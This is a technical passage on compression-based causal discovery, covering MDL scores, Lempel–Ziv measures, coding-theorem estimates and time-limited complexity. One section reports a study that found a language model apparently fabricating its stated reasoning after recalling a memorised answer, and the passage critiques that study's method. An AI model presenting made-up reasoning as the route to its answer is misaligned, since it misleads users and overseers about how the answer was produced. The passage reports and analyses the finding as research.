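where g(X) is positive and N is independent of X. If we subtract the average of Y at each x and divide by its standard deviation there, what remains is independent of X. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models*, proved that this model identifies the direction except in some pathological cases. Klippert and colleagues estimate the spread at each x from the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of Y, so they don't have to assume a particular shape for the noise.

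Fitting the wrong type of curve can lead us to reject the true direction. If we fit a straight line to the earlier example with Y = X² + E, the average residual is ⅓ when X is 0 or 2 and −⅔ when X is 1, so the residuals depend on X. *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models* (2023) proposes a method for detecting such misspecification.

Replacing the independence test with a score that assumes Gaussian noise can also give the wrong direction. The score is the variance of the supposed cause times the variance of the residuals, and the direction with the lower score is chosen. If Y = X + E, with the same X and E as in the table, the score is 0.167 for X → Y and 0.153 for Y → X, so Y → X is chosen, although only X → Y has independent residuals. According to *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022), this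 happens in nearly all linear models with non-Gaussian noise, because a curve fits better than a straight line in the reverse direction.

A more flexible regression method reduces the risk of fitting the wrong curve, but it can overfit. A curve that passes through every data point leaves residuals of zero, which are independent of everything, so both directions pass the independence test. We can guard against this by fitting the curve on one half of the data and testing the residuals on the other.

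## Minimum description length as a computable approximation

Splitting the data is one guard against overfitting. Another is minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. For each curve, we add the bits needed to describe the curve to the bits needed to describe the data using it, and we choose the curve with the smallest total. This rules out a curve that passes through every data point, because describing it takes more bits than it removes from the description of the data. Budhathoki and Vreeken explain in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) that MDL uses only programs that we already know will output the data and halt. This avoids the halting problem, but we can then find only the kinds of structure that the chosen class of programs covers.

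### Bits for the model and bits for the data

A two-part code first describes a model M from the chosen class, then describes the data D with the model's help. The best model is the one that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L is a length in bits. If the model assigns probabilities to data, the second part is −log₂ P(D|M).

To compare two causal directions, we describe the supposed cause first. The score for X → Y is

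L(M_X) + L(x|M_X) + L(M_Y|X) + L(y|x, M_Y|X),

where x and y are the observed values, M_X is a model of the cause and M_Y|X is a model of the mechanism. Swapping X and Y gives the other score, and we infer the direction with the lower one. Janzing and Schölkopf sketched a rule of this kind, but according to Marx and Vreeken they neither built a working code nor tested the idea.

For example, suppose 800 patients each take one of four doses of a drug. X is the dose, and Y is whether the patient has a side effect.

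| Dose | Patients | With side effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 60 |

The side effect is equally common at the three lower doses. Our models are tables of probabilities, and we encode each probability in 5 bits. We use one more bit for each pair of neighbouring values of the supposed cause, to record whether both values use the same row of the table.

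For X → Y, the model needs three probabilities for the doses, since the fourth follows from them. It also needs two side-effect rates and three bits about shared rows. For Y → X, it needs one probability for the side effect, two rows of three dose probabilities, and one bit about shared rows. Apart from small losses due to rounding, the code lengths are:

| Part of the code | X → Y | Y → X |
|---|---|---|
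| Model of the cause | 15 | 5 |
| Data on the cause | 1,400 | 512 |
| Model of the mechanism | 13 | 31 |
| Data on the effect | 425 | 1,313 |
| Total | 1,853 | 1,861 |

Encoding the data takes 1,825 bits under either model, because both imply the same joint distribution. The model in which the dose causes the side effect is 8 bits shorter, so we infer that causal direction.

The 8-bit difference depends on the class of models. If rows couldn't be shared, both directions would need seven probabilities and the scores would tie. In general, if X has a values and Y has b, full tables contain ab − 1 free probabilities in either direction. A richer class could also remove the difference. The three lower doses occur in the ratio 4:2:1 both among patients with the side effect and among those without it. A code that stored this ratio only once would need five probabilities for Y → X, as many as for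 X → Y. Our class favours X → Y because it allows shared rows but not shared ratios.

### Trees and stochastic complexity

In 2016, Budhathoki and Vreeken published a practical method for binary data, in which X and Y may each consist of several variables. Its models are decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions about some of the variables and give, at each end point, a probability for the variable being described. Suppose X consists of ten binary variables, and Y is usually 1 if the first two are both 1 and usually 0 otherwise. A tree can express this with two questions and three end points, while a full table would have 1,024 rows. Each question lengthens the model, so it is worth including only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds to the model.

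The cost of a model still depends on how we choose to write it down. In the dose example, we could have spent 4 or 8 bits on each probability instead of 5. Budhathoki and Vreeken call this version of the principle "crude" MDL and turn to a refined version, which describes the data using the whole class at once. The resulting code length is the stochastic complexity of the data relative to the class:

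S(D) = −log₂ P(D|best model for D) + log₂ R.

To calculate R, we take every possible data set of the same size, find the probability that its best-fitting model in the class gives it, and add up these probabilities. The sum is larger for more flexible classes because they can fit more data sets well.

When a coin with unknown bias is tossed twice, two heads have a probability of 1 under the bias that fits them best, and so do two tails. Each of the two mixed sequences has a probability of ¼ under its best-fitting bias. R is the sum of these four probabilities, 2.5, and its base-2 logarithm is about 1.3 bits. Two heads therefore take 0 + 1.3 = 1.3 bits, and a head followed by a tail takes 2 + 1.3 = 3.3 bits. Every sequence takes 1.3 bits more than it would under its own best-fitting bias, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess.

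Budhathoki and Vreeken use this code length in CISC (causal inference by stochastic complexity). The score for X → Y is S(X) + S(Y|X). Like the independence test SCI, CISC calculates S(Y|X) by grouping the samples by their value of X and adding up the code lengths of Y in each group. The model class contains all distributions over the observed values. The calculation takes time proportional to the sample size.

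CISC no longer depends on an arbitrary number of bits per parameter, but its choice of direction doesn't depend on how X and Y are related. As in the dose example, the best-fitting probabilities give the data the same length in both directions, so the scores can differ only in their log₂ R terms. These terms depend only on how many values each variable has and how often each value occurs. If we shuffled the y-values, destroying any relationship with X, CISC would still choose the same direction by the same margin.

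Suppose a coin toss assigns 50 of 100 patients to a treatment, and 9 treated patients and 1 untreated patient then get a headache. For treatment → headache, the log₂ R terms are 3.7 bits for the treatment and 6.5 bits for the headaches in two groups of 50, or 10.2 bits in total. For headache → treatment, they are 3.7 bits for the headaches and 5.9 bits for the treatments in groups of 10 and 90, or 9.6 bits in total. Because the second total is smaller, CISC infers that headaches cause the treatment. With two-valued variables, it always chooses the more unevenly divided variable as the cause.

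When CISC finds the right direction, it must be because causes and effects in those data tend to have different marginal distributions. Budhathoki and Vreeken suggest that future versions encode the effect for all values of the cause together. This could make the mechanism matter again, because a simple mechanism would have a shorter code.

### Does the score follow from the theory?

Janzing and Schölkopf's rule compares the complexities of distributions, while an MDL score also counts the bits for the data. Including the data could remove the asymmetry between cause and effect, because by the chain rule, the shortest description of the x-values followed by the y-values has the same length, up to a constant, as the shortest description in the opposite order. Janzing and Schölkopf doubted that preferring the direction with the shorter total description follows from the algorithmic Markov condition.

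Marx and Vreeken showed how to include the data while keeping the asymmetry. Their ideal two-part score for X → Y adds a model part, K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)), to a data part, the number of bits needed to encode x given P(X) and y given x and P(Y|X).

They proved that for distributions with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities, the expected value of this score is

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) + H(X,Y) up to a constant.

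The proof starts with the expected complexity of x, which is the entropy H(X) once we know P(X). Once we know x and P(Y|X), a short program can look up the distribution of Y for that x, so the expected complexity of y is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The two entropies add up to H(X,Y), which is the same in both directions, so it cancels when we compare them.

In the earlier example with 1,000-bit strings, the distributions take 2,000 bits to describe for X → Y and 4,000 for Y → X. Each observation of the two strings adds about 1,520 bits on average. With 100 observations, the ideal scores are about 154,000 and 156,000 bits. The difference is still 2,000 bits, but a practical code that wasted 1.5% of the data bits in the causal direction alone would reverse the result.

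Marx and Vreeken also warn against codes that use the data on the supposed cause to shorten the model of the mechanism. In the same example, a large sample of y-values is enough to recover both of the random strings that define the distributions. If Y is the supposed cause, a code that used these strings could describe P(X|Y) in very few bits. The total for Y → X would then fall from 4,000 bits to 2,000, the same as for X → Y. The x-values don't help describe P(Y|X), because P(X) and P(Y|X) are independent.

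Wendong and colleagues reply that the two-part score and the independence of mechanisms remain different principles, and that neither follows from the other. The two-part score doesn't include K(P(X,Y)), so it can't test whether the separate descriptions are as short as the joint one. The independence of mechanisms also concerns sending a known distribution in as few bits as possible, whereas the two-part score concerns sending a data set, so the sender can choose the distribution that gives the shortest total.

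The two principles can give different results, as a variation on the 1,000-bit strings shows. Suppose the string c defines P(X), the string d defines P(Y|X), and the first half of d is a copy of the first half of c. The joint distribution then takes 1,500 bits to describe, while the separate descriptions take 2,000 bits for X → Y and 3,000 for Y → X. X → Y has the lower two-part score by 1,000 bits, but neither direction satisfies the independence of mechanisms, because even 2,000 bits is more than 1,500.

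Marx and Vreeken's theorem shows that if the true direction satisfies the independence of mechanisms, the ideal score will on average not favour the wrong direction by more than a constant. Wendong and colleagues are right that a lower score doesn't show that this condition holds. The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about a practical code, whose lengths are only upper bounds and may be further from the ideal in one direction than in the other.

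### Is the true direction always shorter?

The theoretical background of *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) includes a stronger claim, that the true factorization is "always shorter to describe than a non-causal one", because the noise is mixed with the signal in the reverse direction. The paper proposes training one neural network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and taking the direction that trains faster as the causal one.

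Even if the mechanisms are independent, the theory implies only that the description in the causal direction is no longer than the one in the other direction, up to a constant. The two descriptions can be equally long, as in the earlier linear Gaussian example, where the model in either direction needs two variances and a slope. Tamim acknowledges that no method can find the causal direction in that case.

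In a second counterexample from the same work, family wealth drives both education and income. If we haven't measured wealth, the shortest description may be a direct arrow from education to income. Tamim concludes that compression alone can't tell correlation from causation. A practical code can even give the wrong direction a strictly shorter description, as CISC does in the headache example.

The argument about noise does work for most nonlinear additive noise models, as long as the code treats the residuals as independent of the supposed cause. In the earlier example with Y = X² + E, this code uses 0.92 fewer bits per observation in the causal direction, or 92 fewer bits over 100 observations.

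This saving has a different source from the one in Marx and Vreeken's theorem. In their ideal score, the data take the same number of bits in both directions, and only the models differ. A code restricted to additive noise can't represent the true P(X|Y), so in the reverse direction it uses extra bits on every observation. The total number of extra bits grows in proportion to the sample size, while the number needed to encode a fixed set of parameters grows only logarithmically. In large samples, the score therefore mostly compares how well the additive noise model fits in each direction.

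Wendong and colleagues make the general point that if a class of models makes the causal graph identifiable, then with enough data the best-fitting model in the class has the right graph, and we don't need to count the bits that describe the model. So when an MDL method comes with a proof that it finds the true direction, that guarantee comes from the assumptions about the class.

### Neural networks and Bayesian codes

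Early MDL scores for continuous data, such as Marx and Vreeken's SLOPE (2017), used curves from a fixed list of simple functions, whose parameters are easy to count. If the true curve is very different from everything on the list, the data part of the code becomes too long. The COMIC method in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network instead. For each value of the supposed cause, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the effect.

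Writing down every weight of the network to many decimal places would take far too many bits. COMIC instead describes each weight by a probability distribution, and charges only for the difference between this distribution and a prior chosen in advance. The conditional code length is

(expected bits for the data) + (relative entropy from the prior to the chosen distribution of the weights).

For example, suppose the prior for a weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the data narrow the weight to 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, describing it takes 2.8 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it takes 6.1 bits. A weight that doesn't help predict the effect can keep its prior distribution, which takes 0 bits. So a large network can have a short description when the relationship is simple.

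COMIC encodes the cause much more crudely. It rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, then encodes the supposed cause with a standard Gaussian distribution. After rescaling, this takes the same number of bits for either variable, so the cause's distribution has no effect on the comparison. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the method towards the variable that is closer to Gaussian. A better code would shorten the description of a non-Gaussian cause, but COMIC's comparison leaves out that reduction.

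A limited identifiability result proves that the ideal versions of the two scores differ for some data sets, and so favour one direction for those data sets. This doesn't establish that the favoured direction is the true one. In practice, training may also stop at a poor solution, which makes the code in that direction too long for reasons unrelated to causation.

COMIC approximates a Bayes code, whose length is the negative logarithm of the data's average probability under the prior. Wendong and colleagues explain why a Bayes code is never longer than a two-part code that uses the same prior. Suppose two parameter values each have a prior probability of ½, and the data take 100 bits with either one. A two-part code must also encode which value it uses, so it takes 101 bits. The Bayes code averages the data's probability over both values, so it takes 100 bits.

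Bayesian model selection compares causal directions using the same quantity. Tran's and Wendong's groups both discuss a 2024 method by Anish Dhir and colleagues. It gives each direction a prior probability of ½ and chooses the one under which the data have the higher average probability. This is equivalent to using one bit to encode the direction and a Bayes code to encode the data. The method uses Gaussian processes, a flexible family of priors over curves, which become slow on large data sets.

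Bayesian model selection can favour one causal direction even if both can represent every joint distribution. The prior makes P(cause) and P(effect|cause) independent, which is a statistical version of the independence of mechanisms. If we convert such a prior for X → Y into a prior on P(Y) and P(X|Y), these are usually dependent. The two causal hypotheses therefore put different priors on the joint distribution, so their code lengths differ.

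The choice of prior therefore matters a great deal. In the headache example, suppose all values of each probability are equally likely in advance, independently of the others. The code for headache → treatment is then shorter by

log₂((51 × 51)/(11 × 91)) = 1.4 bits,

where each factor is the size of a group plus one. This is the same mistake that CISC makes. If we instead spread the prior evenly over all joint distributions of treatment and headache, the two directions tie for every possible data set. Tran and colleagues explain that such ties require the prior for each direction to remain independent when we convert it to the other direction, as this one does.

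### Causation defined by the selected program

The methods so far assume that a true causal direction exists and that a short code can help find it. Wendong and colleagues propose a different definition of causation for cases where the data can't identify the direction. They look for the program that best compresses data from several environments. X "algorithmically causes" Y if this program contains a routine that computes the probabilities of Y from X, and no routine that computes the probabilities of X from Y.

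Suppose we have data on physical health and sleep quality from several countries. Health varies between countries, but its effect on sleep is the same everywhere. A program that predicts sleep from health can store the rule for sleep once and use it for every country. A program that predicts health from sleep may need a different rule for each country, because P(health|sleep) depends on how common good health is. In that case, the first program compresses the data better, even though we never intervened on either variable.

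Wendong and colleagues make the search computable by restricting the form of the programs, but not the distributions the programs can represent. Their score, finite codebook complexity, adds the length of the program to the length of the encoded data. Reusing a mechanism shortens the program. If there are ten environments and 18 candidate distributions for X, naming one candidate for each environment takes 42 bits. A program can instead state how many different candidates it uses and which ones, then assign them to environments. This takes about 18 bits for two candidates, 33 for four and 43 for seven, so it is shorter only if the environments share enough of them. The score roughly doubles these figures, because its method of marking where the program ends doubles the program's length.

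Their first experiment simulates this situation. Each of ten environments has ten observations, in which X is a count from 0 to 17 and Y equals X plus noise. The rule for Y is the same everywhere, but X has two, four or seven different distributions across the ten environments. Choosing the program that fits best tends to give the true number of distributions for X, and sometimes more. Minimising the full score often gives fewer, because with ten observations per environment, an extra distribution may add more bits than it removes. With larger samples, minimising the score gives more distributions. The experiment considers only programs in which X causes Y, so it tests when programs share mechanisms but not the choice of causal direction.

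The second experiment does include both directions. It has five environments with ten observations each, and Y is always a multiple of X plus Gaussian noise. Both directions fit any single environment equally well. Across all five, X → Y needs eight numbers: three variances of X, three slopes and two noise variances. The equivalent models in the reverse direction need eleven: four variances of Y, four slopes and three noise variances. An exact description of the five distributions is therefore shorter for X → Y. With samples this small, however, the score selected a program with fewer than eight numbers, which fits less exactly but is shorter overall. In discussing the result, Wendong and colleagues don't say which direction that program used.

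The direction the score favors also depends on the machine that runs the programs. Wendong and colleagues describe a machine that stores every joint distribution as one table of fixed size. All programs on this machine are equally long, so the score depends only on fit and favors neither direction. Description lengths on restricted machines like this one can differ by more than a constant, unlike those on universal machines. Wendong and colleagues accept that the choice of machine is subjective and compare it to choosing a class of models in ordinary causal inference.

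Wendong and colleagues' definition avoids the earlier problem of a cause and a mechanism that share a variance, since a program can use the same number twice without this ruling out the program's causal direction. But the definition leaves out part of what people usually mean by causation. The statement that X algorithmically causes Y describes the selected program and doesn't imply that changing X would change Y. They intend the definition for data in which nobody knows what differs between the environments, such as the text used to train language models. For randomised experiments on each variable, they consider Pearl's framework more convincing.

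## File compressors, time limits and other computable measures

Independence tests and most description-length methods need repeated observations, so we can't use them to check whether one essay copies another. For single objects we need a computable measure of the information in a string. Steudel and colleagues worked out which properties such a measure must have to replace Kolmogorov complexity in the causal Markov condition.

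### Three requirements for an information measure

Let R(S) be the amount of information in a set S of objects. The requirements are:

- The empty set contains no information.
- Adding an object to a set never lowers R.
- R is submodular, which means that R(S) + R(T) ≥ R(S ∪ T) + R(S ∩ T) for any two sets. Here S ∪ T contains the objects in either set, and S ∩ T those in both.

Submodularity is a rule of diminishing returns, under which an object adds no more information to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, let R be the number of different words in a set of texts, leaving out words like "the". If an essay adds 60 new words to one book, it adds at most 60 to that book and a second one together. If R instead counted pairs of different words, two texts of ten different words each, with no words in common, would have 45 pairs each but 190 together. They would then share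 45 + 45 − 190 = −100 units of information, a nonsensical result that submodularity rules out.

With such a measure, we can replace K with R in the earlier formula for the information that x and y share given z, and the three forms of the Markov condition are again equivalent. Steudel and colleagues also proved that the condition holds when the noise inputs are jointly independent and each object contains no information, as measured by R, beyond what its parents and its noise contain. For word counts, this means that authors use only their own vocabulary and words from the texts they have read.

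The choice of measure therefore determines which causal influences we can detect. If we counted distinct words, a novel and its French translation would have almost nothing in common. For periodic signals, the measure could be the logarithm of the time after which they all repeat together. Signals with periods of 12 and 18 seconds repeat together every 36 seconds, so they share log₂ 12 + log₂ 18 − log₂ 36 = 2.6 bits. Given a third signal with a period of 6 seconds, they share nothing.

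With word counts, the information that x and y share given z is the number of words that occur in both x and y but not in z, so conditioning on z can only reduce it. If z is a collider that borrows from two unrelated texts, x and y, they stay independent given z, which violates faithfulness. Steudel and colleagues weaken the faithfulness assumption to cover this case. The graph must explain the independence of x and y given a set of objects only if no smaller part of that set makes them independent. The PC algorithm still finds the collider, because x and y are independent when z is not held fixed.

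### Counting copied passages

Many file compressors use methods that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv developed in the 1970s, which replace a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence. The related measure that Steudel and colleagues use, Lempel–Ziv information, is the number of pieces into which we cut a string when we read it from left to right. Each piece is the longest passage that we can copy from earlier in the string, plus one more symbol. For example, 000100101100110 becomes

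0 | 001 | 00101 | 10011 | 0,

so its Lempel–Ziv information is 5. If we add a separator and a second copy of the string, the whole copy forms just one more piece. The two copies therefore share 5 + 5 − 6 = 4 units.

A string assembled from k passages of its parents and its noise adds at most k pieces, so the measure suits mechanisms that copy a few long passages. It would miss most of the connection between a text and the same text written backwards, just as compressors miss the connection between a text and its encrypted copy.

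Lempel–Ziv information doesn't quite meet the three requirements, because the number of pieces depends on the order in which we join the strings. Steudel and colleagues proved that shared information never falls below −1 in one fixed arrangement. They conjectured that violations grow at most logarithmically with length for sets of strings in general. They also tried a measure based on grammars, which replace repeated passages with symbols. The string 1001110001000 becomes A11BB, where A stands for 100 and B for A0, and these three rules total 10 symbols. This measure never falls when we add a string, but it violated submodularity in their experiments.

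In the first experiment, the researchers translated an English text of 1,000 to 5,000 characters into a randomly chosen European language and back, then repeated the process on the result twice more, which gave four versions including the original. The PC algorithm recovered the correct Markov-equivalence class for the four versions every time. With Lempel–Ziv information, one independence threshold worked for all the starting texts, while the grammar measure needed a different threshold for each.

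The second experiment used sets of four strings built from random passages of *Anna Karenina*, with passages shared between strings according to the causal graph. The table shows how often the algorithm recovered the right class in 100 attempts.

| Causal graph | Passage length | Lempel–Ziv | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b → d and a → c → d | 100–200 | 98% | 53% |
| a → b → d and a → c → d | 300–500 | 100% | 56% |
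| a and b both cause c and d | 100–200 | 95% | 97% |
| a and b both cause c and d | 300–500 | 100% | 99% |

Any two English passages share common words and phrases, so the researchers conditioned everything on a separate 5,000-character passage, which plays the same role as the code h for human genomes. All the shared information here consisted of copied passages, so the high success rates show that the method works when its assumption about mechanisms holds. The translations are a harder test because a translator can reword any sentence.

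### Compression of time series

Compression-complexity causality (CCC) applies a similar idea to time series. Like Granger causality, it tests whether the past of Y helps account for the next values of X. Kathpalia and Nagaraj (2019), in *Data-based intervention approach for Complexity-Causality measure*, measure complexity by "effort to compress", the number of steps needed to reduce a sequence until all its remaining symbols are the same. Each step replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. For example, 12121112 becomes 33113, 4113, 513, 63 and finally 7, so its complexity is 5. Dividing by 7, the maximum for a sequence of eight symbols, gives 0.71.

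To calculate the CCC from Y to X, we take a short block of new x-values:

1. Append the block to the past of X, and record how much the complexity rises.
2. Append the same block to the past of X and to the past of Y, and record how much their joint complexity rises.
3. Subtract the second rise from the first, and average the result over the whole series.

The second step only rearranges recorded numbers, but Kathpalia and Nagaraj call it an intervention because it creates a series that never occurred. Nobody changes Y and observes what happens to X, so the result is still an inference from observations.

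CCC can be negative, unlike transfer entropy, its counterpart in Shannon's theory. In an example from Kathpalia and Nagaraj's *Causality Testing* (2017), Y increases by 1 at each step, and X increases by the remainder when an earlier value of Y is divided by 5. The CCC from Y to X was −0.096, which they interpret as "negative causality", influence that makes X harder to compress. The CCC from X to Y was −0.032, although X has no influence on Y. We can therefore interpret a value only after testing whether it differs significantly from zero.

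The original CCC handles only one measured quantity per system. *Compression complexity with ordinal patterns for robust causal inference* (Kathpalia, Manshour and Paluš, 2022) extends it to systems with several dimensions by using a single symbol for each pattern in the order of the values.

Pranay and Nagaraj (2020), in *Causal Discovery using Compression-Complexity Measures*, drop the requirement that the data have a time order. They infer a grammar from each of two sequences, and take X to be the cause if its grammar compresses Y better than Y's grammar compresses X. This rule has a problem like the one Fortnow pointed out for conditional complexities. An anthology's grammar compresses a story in it very well, but the story's grammar compresses only a small part of the anthology, so the rule would imply that the anthology caused the story, even if the editor copied the story from a magazine.

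Pranay and Nagaraj applied their measures to genomes of the virus that causes COVID-19. Harikrishnan, Bhilare and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary Based Pattern Entropy for Causal Direction Discovery*, compared several such measures on genomes from 19 countries. They asked whether a country's later genomes came from the first one reported there or from the global reference genome. The answer depended heavily on how they measured compression. One measure based on effort to compress favoured the first local genome in 14 countries, while another such measure and a Lempel–Ziv measure favoured it in only three.

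When Harikrishnan and colleagues simulated pairs of series that had no influence on each other, all the methods they compared, including their own, reported a direction. Each method compares two numbers and reports independence only if they are equal, which rarely happens in a finite sample. The researchers recommend adding significance tests.

### Output frequencies of small programs

The coding theorem method, which Hector Zenil and colleagues developed, looks for short programs instead of repeated passages. It relies on a theorem by Levin, which *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) states as

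probability of x ≈ 2^(−K(x)),

where the probability is that a universal machine prints x when given a random program. Researchers run a large class of small machines and count how often each string appears. If one in 1,024 of the machines that halt prints a string, the estimate of its complexity is 10 bits.

Running enough machines is feasible only for very short strings. The block decomposition method handles longer strings by cutting them into blocks, then adding up the estimated complexity of each different block and the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. If a 12-bit block has an estimated complexity of 30 bits, the estimate for ten copies of it is 30 + log₂ 10 ≈ 33.3 bits. The estimate for ten different blocks of the same complexity is 300 bits, even if they are consecutive blocks of the binary digits of π. The method can therefore detect a rule within a block, but not a rule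 that produces one block from another.

For causal discovery, Zenil and colleagues delete parts of an object, such as links in a network, and re-estimate its complexity each time. Parts with similar effects on the estimate may come from the same mechanism. Like the splicing in CCC, this changes a description of the system, not the system itself. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this approach but explicitly does not claim that "algorithmic complexity alone identifies causal truth".

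The same work describes the coding theorem method as an approximation within a specified finite class of machines and running times. The restriction is serious because the constant in Levin's theorem can easily exceed the complexity of a 12-bit block. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* adds that natural systems are not universal machines running purely random programs, but reports that approximations to Levin's rule have worked in practice because simple outputs tend to be more common in many real systems.

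### Language models as codes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. This gives a code in which a token with probability ⅛ takes 3 bits. A text's code length is the sum of its tokens' code lengths, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this is an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. The constant has to include the size of the model. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, so the code lengths are useful only if we treat the model as background knowledge.

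These lengths can also violate the requirement that adding an object never lowers the information. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) notes that a single token in a prompt can shorten the description of a long text by hundreds of bits. Suppose the token takes 17 bits and cuts the text from 900 bits to 500. Together they take 517 bits, less than the text alone. Kolmogorov complexity can't drop in this way by more than a constant, because a program for the text could include the token.

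Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, used token probabilities to infer whether a language model's reasoning led to its answer, or whether the model had memorised the answer and made up the reasoning afterwards. They compared the code length of the reasoning followed by the answer with that of the answer followed by the reasoning. If the code was shorter with the reasoning first, they inferred that the reasoning caused the answer.

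With the original model, Lin and colleagues found that the description was shorter when the reasoning came first, by 14.8 units on problems they later used for training and by 13.7 on other problems. After they trained the model mostly on bare answers, and then with reinforcement learning on the same problems, the difference fell to 0.9 on the training problems and 4.3 on the others. They concluded that the model now worked backwards from a remembered answer in about half the cases.

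The causal interpretation is doubtful. Janzing and Schölkopf's rule compares the complexities of distributions, whereas the code lengths here are for individual texts. If all the probabilities came from one joint distribution, the two orders would have exactly the same length, because any joint distribution can be factored in either order. Any difference therefore shows that the model's probabilities are inconsistent between the two orders. A model that usually writes its reasoning first will be worse at predicting texts that start with the answer, and training on bare answers should reduce this gap. An average near zero could also mean that most differences were small, rather than that positive and negative ones cancelled out. Lin and colleagues have more direct evidence of memorisation, since the correct answer became much more probable in the model's early layers.

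### Programs with a time limit

Another computable measure is the time-limited complexity Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. We can always find it by running every candidate program for up to t steps, but for a 100-bit string and a limit of a million steps, this takes about 10³⁶ steps.

A time limit can break the chain rule. Suppose f is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and that it maps each 1,000-bit string to a 1,000-bit string of its own. Let x be 1,000 random bits and y = f(x), and suppose no method can recover x from y within the time limit with a probability above 2⁻³⁰⁰. Then for nearly all x, a program that recovers x from y in time must contain about 300 bits of hints, because otherwise a program guessed at random would recover x with a probability above 2⁻³⁰⁰.

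Describing x and then y takes about 1,000 bits, since y follows quickly from x. Describing y and then x takes at least about 1,300 bits. So knowing x saves 1,000 bits in describing y, but knowing y saves at most about 700 in describing x. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Luc Longpré and Sarah Mocas with the general result that this symmetry fails for time-limited complexity if one-way functions exist.

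The theory of causal graphs depends on this symmetry. Without it, the total length in the recursive form of the Markov condition can depend on the order in which we describe the objects, and "x is independent of y" may not mean the same as "y is independent of x". We could restore symmetry by defining the information in x given y as Kᵗ(x,y) − Kᵗ(y). But in the example that difference is about zero, even though no short, fast program can produce x from y.

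The asymmetry might itself be evidence of causal direction. A natural process has to produce the effect from the cause in the time available, but nothing has to produce the cause from the effect. Janzing described a model in which predicting the effect is easy and recovering the cause is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In a logic circuit, for example, we can follow the signals from known switch settings to find out whether a lamp is on, but if we know only that the lamp is on, finding settings that light it can require a very long search.

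This evidence would be useful only for some mechanisms, because many processes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, are easy to calculate in both directions. The asymmetry also doesn't exclude a common cause. If a computer generates x, calculates y = f(x), and sends x to one person and y to another, y is easy to calculate from x, but changing the first person's copy of x wouldn't change the second person's y.

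Measuring the asymmetry is also difficult. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if every efficient algorithm fails to compute Kᵗ for at least a small fraction of strings. For programs that may use random numbers, *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) proves that there are no one-way functions if and only if, at infinitely many string lengths, symmetry holds for most pairs of strings from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. So if we could compute Kᵗ efficiently for nearly all strings, the asymmetry would largely disappear from typical data at those lengths.

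Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length instead of limiting the time, so a search through 2³⁰⁰ possibilities adds about 300 bits. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, report that Detlef Ronneburger proved in 2004, without assuming that one-way functions exist, that symmetry fails for Kt.

One version of Kolmogorov complexity lets programs guess, as long as every guess leads either to the right string or to a report of failure. Such a program can recover x from f(x) by guessing x and checking the guess with f, so one-way functions no longer create an asymmetry. Goldberg and colleagues proved that symmetry holds on average for versions that also use random numbers. They expect it to fail for some strings, because otherwise several classes of problems that researchers believe to be different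 would be the same. They also proved lower bounds on the computation needed to estimate these measures, including one for circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial.

None of these results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *Podcast about the Topic*. Estimates of search times that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported. Recovering the cause in Janzing's model is still NP-hard, but we can no longer assume that it takes exponential time.

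### Logical depth

Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is the least time in which a program close to the shortest possible length can produce an object. A string of 1,000 zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A record of 1,000 coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program essentially contains the string and copies it out. A string is deep if every program close to the shortest possible length takes a long time to produce it.

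Bennett showed that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, which could help identify causal direction. If x is shallow, y is deep, and we know that the process linking them is fast and adds no other deep input, then x can't have produced y, but y may have produced x. If the process may have been slow, both directions remain possible.

Logical depth is uncomputable too, because it depends on the length of the shortest program. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes work that approximates it by the time needed to decompress an image, but that time depends on the compressor's format. Lempel–Ziv decompression mostly copies passages, so it is fast for nearly every file of a given size, including files whose shortest programs would run for years.

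## How the substitutes perform on data with known causes

We can test these methods on data whose causal direction we already know, but such data are scarce. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) describes the Tübingen cause-effect pairs as the only real-world benchmark for two variables.

### The Tübingen pairs

Mooij and colleagues assembled the pairs from fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. Their 2016 journal article describes 100 pairs from 37 data sets, and the collection has since grown to 108. Each pair has joint observations of two variables and a label stating which variable is the cause.

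Mooij and colleagues labeled the cause in each pair using what is known about the subject. One pair is altitude and temperature at German weather stations, and warming a station would not change its altitude. Another is the age and length of abalone, where age has to be the cause. The benchmark therefore contains relationships whose direction is fairly obvious, and a method that does well on them may do worse on the disputed cases where we would want to use it.

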